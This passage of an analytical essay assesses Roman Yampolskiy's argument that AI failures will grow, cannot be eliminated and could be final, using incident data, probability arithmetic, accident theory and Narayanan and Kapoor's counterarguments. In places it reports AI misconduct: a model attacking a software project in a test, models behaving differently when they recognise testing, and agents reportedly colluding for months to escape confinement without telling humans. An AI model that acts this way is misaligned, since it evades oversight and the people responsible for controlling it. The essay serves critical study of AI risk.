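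The MIT project found, however, that the share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to Yampolskiy's list, fell between 2021 and 2025. The number of such failures may still have risen, because total incidents more than tripled over those years. Even if the share had halved, the number would have risen by 80% or more. The project also warns that its data depend on voluntary reports and that its language model makes some mistakes.

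### Severity

Claim 2 could mean that the average failure gets worse or that the worst one does. For the average, the main source is again the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate the severity of harm in several categories from the reports on each incident. The *AI Incident Tracker* shows that harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year.

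These ratings are weak evidence. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm each. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, which the project calls only "Fair", on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Several language models matched or beat that score when compared with the experts' final agreed ratings, but this is not a demanding test with so few incidents and so much disagreement between the experts. Changes in press coverage could also explain the trend. A chatbot's rude replies made headlines in 2016, and journalists may since have stopped reporting such minor cases, which would raise the average severity of the ones they do report.

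Trout and colleagues think the worst AI failures are becoming more severe. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025, a solar company sued Google, alleging that Google's AI search feature had made up claims that cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since brought a growing number of lawsuits over deaths that they blame on chatbots. Trout and colleagues expect these cases to lead to larger payouts.

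This is good evidence that chatbots are now involved in more serious events than they were in 2022. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, because Yampolskiy's list already included deaths in 2015 and 2016. The examples are also a selection, and some are allegations that no court has yet decided. More incidents also tend to produce a worse worst case even if nothing else changes, just as the tallest of 362 people is likely to be taller than the tallest of 90.

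### Capability and the example of flying

Trout and colleagues think AI may be failing less often but more seriously. They cite tests in which successive generations of models became more accurate and less harmful, but also studies in which reliability, such as giving consistent answers, improved more slowly than capability. In a July 2026 test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, without causing harm. The UK AI Security Institute later reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models attacked less, although they also said more often that they were being tested.

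Yampolskiy has kept to the stronger version of his forecast. In a 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that accidents are "proportionate to capabilities". Fridman replied that automation had made flying safer. If claim 1 is about the failure rate, this is a direct objection to it, because accidents per flight fell as aviation systems became more capable. It is a weaker objection to claim 2, because a technology's failures can be very rare and still very severe, as when a single air crash kills hundreds of people.

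Every system on Yampolskiy's list is a narrow AI, like an autopilot. He could answer that the safety record of aircraft might not carry over to AGI, because autopilots are narrow and an AGI would fail in new ways. But then the failures of chess programs, chatbots and factory robots would be weak evidence about AGI too.

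## Whether failures can be eliminated, and whether one could be final

### The rule and its predictions

Yampolskiy's third claim, that nobody can eliminate AI failures, requires only that each system eventually fail at least once, whether or not the failure rate is rising. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker conclude from the list that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. They admit that this rule may seem trivial, but they call it a powerful tool for prediction and use it to make eight forecasts. The Mind Matters reprint omits the one about sex robots.

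Some of these forecasts are easier to check than others. One is that a Mars robot will misjudge its surroundings and fall into a crater. That event would be easy to recognise, but the forecast has no deadline, so ten years of safe driving wouldn't count against it. Another is that hiring software will be biased and therefore pick poor workers. An employer could test this by comparing the software's choices with people hired in other ways. The test would need to measure bias and poor hires separately, since software could unfairly reject one group and still choose good workers from another.

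The most informative forecast is that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients in ways a human doctor would not. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a close match in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who has yet to make the diagnosis.

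Other forecasts are too vague to be proven wrong, such as that joke-writing software will "occasionally" be unfunny or that virtual worlds "may not be compelling". The rule is also of little use to a hospital buying a diagnostic tool. The hospital already expects some mistakes and needs to know how many there will be and how serious, which the rule doesn't predict.

The thesis that every security system eventually fails has a similar problem. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's catalogue of picked locks and other breaches shows only that each *kind* of defence has failed somewhere. Many individual locks are discarded without ever having been picked. And if one can always reply that a system that hasn't failed will do so later, no counterexample is possible.

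They also argue that the problem of AGI safety could be "reduced" to the problem of making one particular person safe, which thousands of years of law, education and religion have not achieved. In computer science, reducing problem A to problem B means that a solution to B would also solve A. A way to make people safe would therefore help with AGI, but the lack of one doesn't show that AGI safety is impossible, because AGI might have an easier solution. They would need a reduction in the opposite direction to show that AGI safety is at least as hard as making a person safe.

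### The arithmetic of "eventually"

There is a better argument for the rule. Suppose a system has the same chance of failure, p, every time someone uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after a million uses and over 99.99% after ten million. In the 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy imagines a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, or about 3 × 10^18 decisions. To keep the total chance of failure at 1%, the chance per decision would have to be about one in 300 billion billion.

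But p can fall as engineers fix faults. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.5% in the first year and halves every year after that. The yearly chances are 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, which add up to 1%. The chance that the system ever fails is therefore at most 1%, even though some risk remains every year.

The result is different if the chance falls more slowly, to a half of its first-year value in year two, a third in year three, a quarter in year four and so on. The sum of the yearly chances then grows without limit, so failure is certain in the long run if the years are independent. But the cumulative chance of failure would take about 10^60 years to reach 50%, so this certainty may not matter in practice.

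The rule therefore needs a premise about how quickly safety improves compared with how much people use the system. The list can't supply one, because it doesn't track any system over time or record how often people used it. Yampolskiy offers something like this premise on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he says that developers can reach 99.9% confidence and then get closer to 100%, but only with exponentially more resources, and that a system that rewrites its own code may undo earlier guarantees. If he is right, p might fall slowly or even rise. His argument comes from his work on verification, meaning proof that software does what its designers intended, and he accepts that such proofs are possible for small, fixed programs.

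### Accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a reason to expect accidents that doesn't involve counting past ones. In his normal accident theory, which he developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that the parts interact in ways the operators can't follow, and tight coupling means that there is so little slack between the parts that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it.

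Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argues that many AI systems have both properties, and he cites Yampolskiy's preprint in support. They are opaque, and many act faster than the nuclear plants Perrow had in mind. Extra safety devices can cause accidents, because each one adds a part that may fail unnoticed and because they can make operators too trusting. In the 2003 Gulf War, Patriot air defences shot down friendly aircraft partly because their crews trusted the automated system.

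Maas's conclusion is more conditional than Yampolskiy's. He thinks software that advises on prison sentences is less prone to such accidents, because courts act slowly enough for someone to catch a mistake. He expects the worst problems in war and other fast, competitive settings. He suggests making AI systems less opaque, limiting their speed or autonomy outside their intended setting, and using varied designs so that one fault doesn't affect them all. Maas also warns that familiar accidents with factory robots, self-driving cars and chatbots may lead people to underestimate failures in fast, networked systems. Yampolskiy's list includes accidents of all three kinds, though Maas isn't criticising the list.

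Williams and Yampolskiy compare Perrow's theory with high reliability theory, which studies organisations that run dangerous systems for long periods without a major accident. These organisations train constantly, build in backups and let the people on the spot make decisions. Williams and Yampolskiy report that Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two theories. Given enough time, the gaps in every layer of protection will line up and cause an accident, but "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if this would take longer than the system's working life. A good safety record can also make an organisation careless, so it has to keep working to stay reliable.

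Williams and Yampolskiy also write that a technology's failures tend to become fewer and less catastrophic as it matures, because people understand it better. This fits poorly with Yampolskiy's forecast of steadily worse failures, unless AI keeps changing faster than people can understand it. But even simple machines can surprise experts. They estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars' worth of damage, then added a footnote about a sleeping woman whose hair got caught in one and who had to be freed by paramedics.

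### From many failures to a final one

To argue for claim 4, that one failure could be final, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker start from the view that AGI is a "superset" of narrow systems and will have all of those systems' failures and more. But a system that can do everything narrow systems do won't necessarily make the same mistakes. The digital assistant that started calling its user Ambulance had misunderstood a simple request, and a system with a person's general understanding would be less likely to misunderstand it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker have better reason to expect new and combined failures.

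They then argue that safety becomes all or nothing, because people either have a controlled superintelligence or they don't. Developers couldn't find its faults by releasing an almost finished version to test users, as software companies do, because only one test run would be possible. Yampolskiy made a similar point on the podcast The Great Simplification on 1 September 2026. He said a new model might be able to escape while its developers are still testing it, so even the test may come too late.

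Extrapolating from past failures, as Yampolskiy does, is in tension with saying that AGI's failures have a fundamentally different impact. If AGI fails much as narrow AI does, the list is reassuring, since people could recover from every failure on it. The more AGI differs from narrow AI, the less the list helps predict its failures.

The best reply is that the list only has to show that failures happen, while the stakes come from a separate argument. Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that today's systems can do only limited damage when they fail. A system that could affect all of humanity could do damage on that scale. Similarly, small house fires can show that wiring is sometimes faulty, while other evidence shows that faulty wiring would be worse in a fireworks factory.

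However, the argument uses "failure" in two senses. The list counts even AlphaGo's lost game, whereas claim 4 is about people losing control of a system. A superintelligence could lose at Go without endangering anyone. The argument therefore also needs evidence that advanced systems will escape control, and the list contains almost none.

Yampolskiy discussed a more relevant example when Nate Hagens, the host of The Great Simplification, asked him about a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. Yampolskiy said that thousands of AI agents had worked together for four months to break out of their confinement, and that none had reported the others to humans. As he described it, this was a failure of control, though not a final one.

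### Whether people would get a warning

Lex Fridman, who put his objections to Yampolskiy in person, thinks AI will improve gradually enough for people to see danger coming. He doubts that models could go from helping write emails to destroying civilisation in a single generation. He argues that people would see a smaller disaster first and could then regulate AI and build defences.

Yampolskiy replied on the Lex Fridman Podcast that developers discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes years later. He added that a capable system might behave well until it had enough power to stop doing so. Maas partly supports him, since he thinks opaque systems may give few warnings because operators can't recognise a near miss. Yampolskiy's account of the Hugging Face incident supports both him and Fridman. The incident was a warning well short of catastrophe, as Fridman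 expected, but Yampolskiy says nobody noticed it for months.

Fridman also read out a post by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun wrote that people build AI and have "agency in what it becomes", so they control its risks. Yampolskiy answered that this was true of older programs with handwritten rules, but that developers now grow models from data, like plants, and then find out what they have grown. This is a good objection to the idea that building something guarantees control over it, but it doesn't show that people have no choice about whether to train a model or what to connect it to.

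Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize that choice more. They don't discuss Yampolskiy's article, but they reject the view of AI that claim 4 depends on. They think the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent, and they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. In their view, the danger comes from a system's power rather than its intelligence, and people can limit how much power they give it.

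In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations won't trust a system with important decisions until it has handled minor ones well. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They mention the boat-racing program on Yampolskiy's list, but think that systems trained like it would be ineffective in the real world before they became dangerous.

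Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards include monitoring, limited access, and devices that stop a system or return it to a safe state. Several come from system safety, a branch of engineering. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) also takes seven lessons from that field for preventing harm from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect any one safeguard to be perfect. They want society to be resilient enough to limit the damage when one fails, so they reject the idea that safety is all or nothing.

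They call catastrophe from an AI that acts against its makers' intentions a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. They also think no past events resemble it closely enough to give a probability. If they are right, nobody can calculate the chance of a final failure from a list like Yampolskiy's.

The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is its reliance on early tests, because a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass them. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI to catch it. But newer Claude models behaved better in the UK AI Security Institute's tests and also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where Maas expects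 some of the worst accidents.

### Whether accidents make people more careful

Yampolskiy doubts that people would act on a warning. He argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that small accidents work like vaccines, because they leave people better able to tolerate a big one. If AI killed 12 people, he said, others would point out that smoking kills more and carry on. Similarly, CSET's *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat* describes governments, businesses and armed forces preparing to use fragile AI even though faulty face recognition had already led to false arrests.

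Other accidents have led to corrections. The 2010 flash crash, which is on Yampolskiy's list, led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that can halt the market. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped ruin two self-driving car businesses, Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits part of aviation's dramatic improvement in safety to the lessons US investigators take from each crash. Nuclear power provoked such a strong backlash in many countries that the industry never reached its potential.

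Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media, where regulators have been slow and researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do. They attribute the difference partly to how easily people can trace the harm to a product. A car crash is sudden and obvious. An AI failure that nobody notices for months would be more like the harms of social media, and people might be just as slow to correct it.

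Most of these corrections also let the technology continue. For example, Waymo kept developing self-driving cars after Cruise lost its licence. Yampolskiy's basic point was that accidents don't stop research, and only nuclear power comes close to a counterexample. But the vaccine comparison also implies that accidents make people less careful, and the flash crash, self-driving cars and aviation are evidence against that.

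Yampolskiy's own account of 2026 is mixed. On The Great Simplification, he said he would have expected the Hugging Face incident to scare people out of building anything more capable, and found it "a bit annoying" that it hadn't. He also listed hopeful signs. The US government had banned a few models, the heads of leading labs had said they might be open to a pause, and about 1,200 lab workers had asked for help to slow down. He didn't say that the incident caused any of this, but society doesn't seem to be growing used to the danger.

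### Yampolskiy's position in 2026

In the preprint, Yampolskiy thought a ban on AGI couldn't work. He now wants a permanent ban on general superintelligence and says a pause would not be enough. He told The Great Simplification that the United States and China should press all the top labs to stop together, while work continued on narrow tools such as programs that predict how proteins fold. When Hagens asked whether people could stop there, he replied, "Not doing things is very easy." That answer is closer to LeCun's belief in human choice than his reply to LeCun suggests. It also leaves out his earlier worry that a small team might build an AGI in a garage.

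People often quote Yampolskiy as putting the chance that AI will cause human extinction above 99%. He told Hagens that this figure expresses his view that a controlled superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and is not a calculated probability. Such a system would have to be a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake, whatever it learned and whoever attacked it. But physicists reject perpetual motion because it would break well-tested laws, such as the conservation of energy, and Yampolskiy's thesis about security has no comparable support.

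A superintelligence that nobody could control wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. According to the preprint, an AGI might, by luck, turn out to be neutral towards people. Yampolskiy now says that once control is lost, it is only a question of time before the system "decides to do something with us". But he also insists that nobody can predict what a more intelligent system will do, which makes it hard to be more than 99% sure that it would choose to kill everyone.
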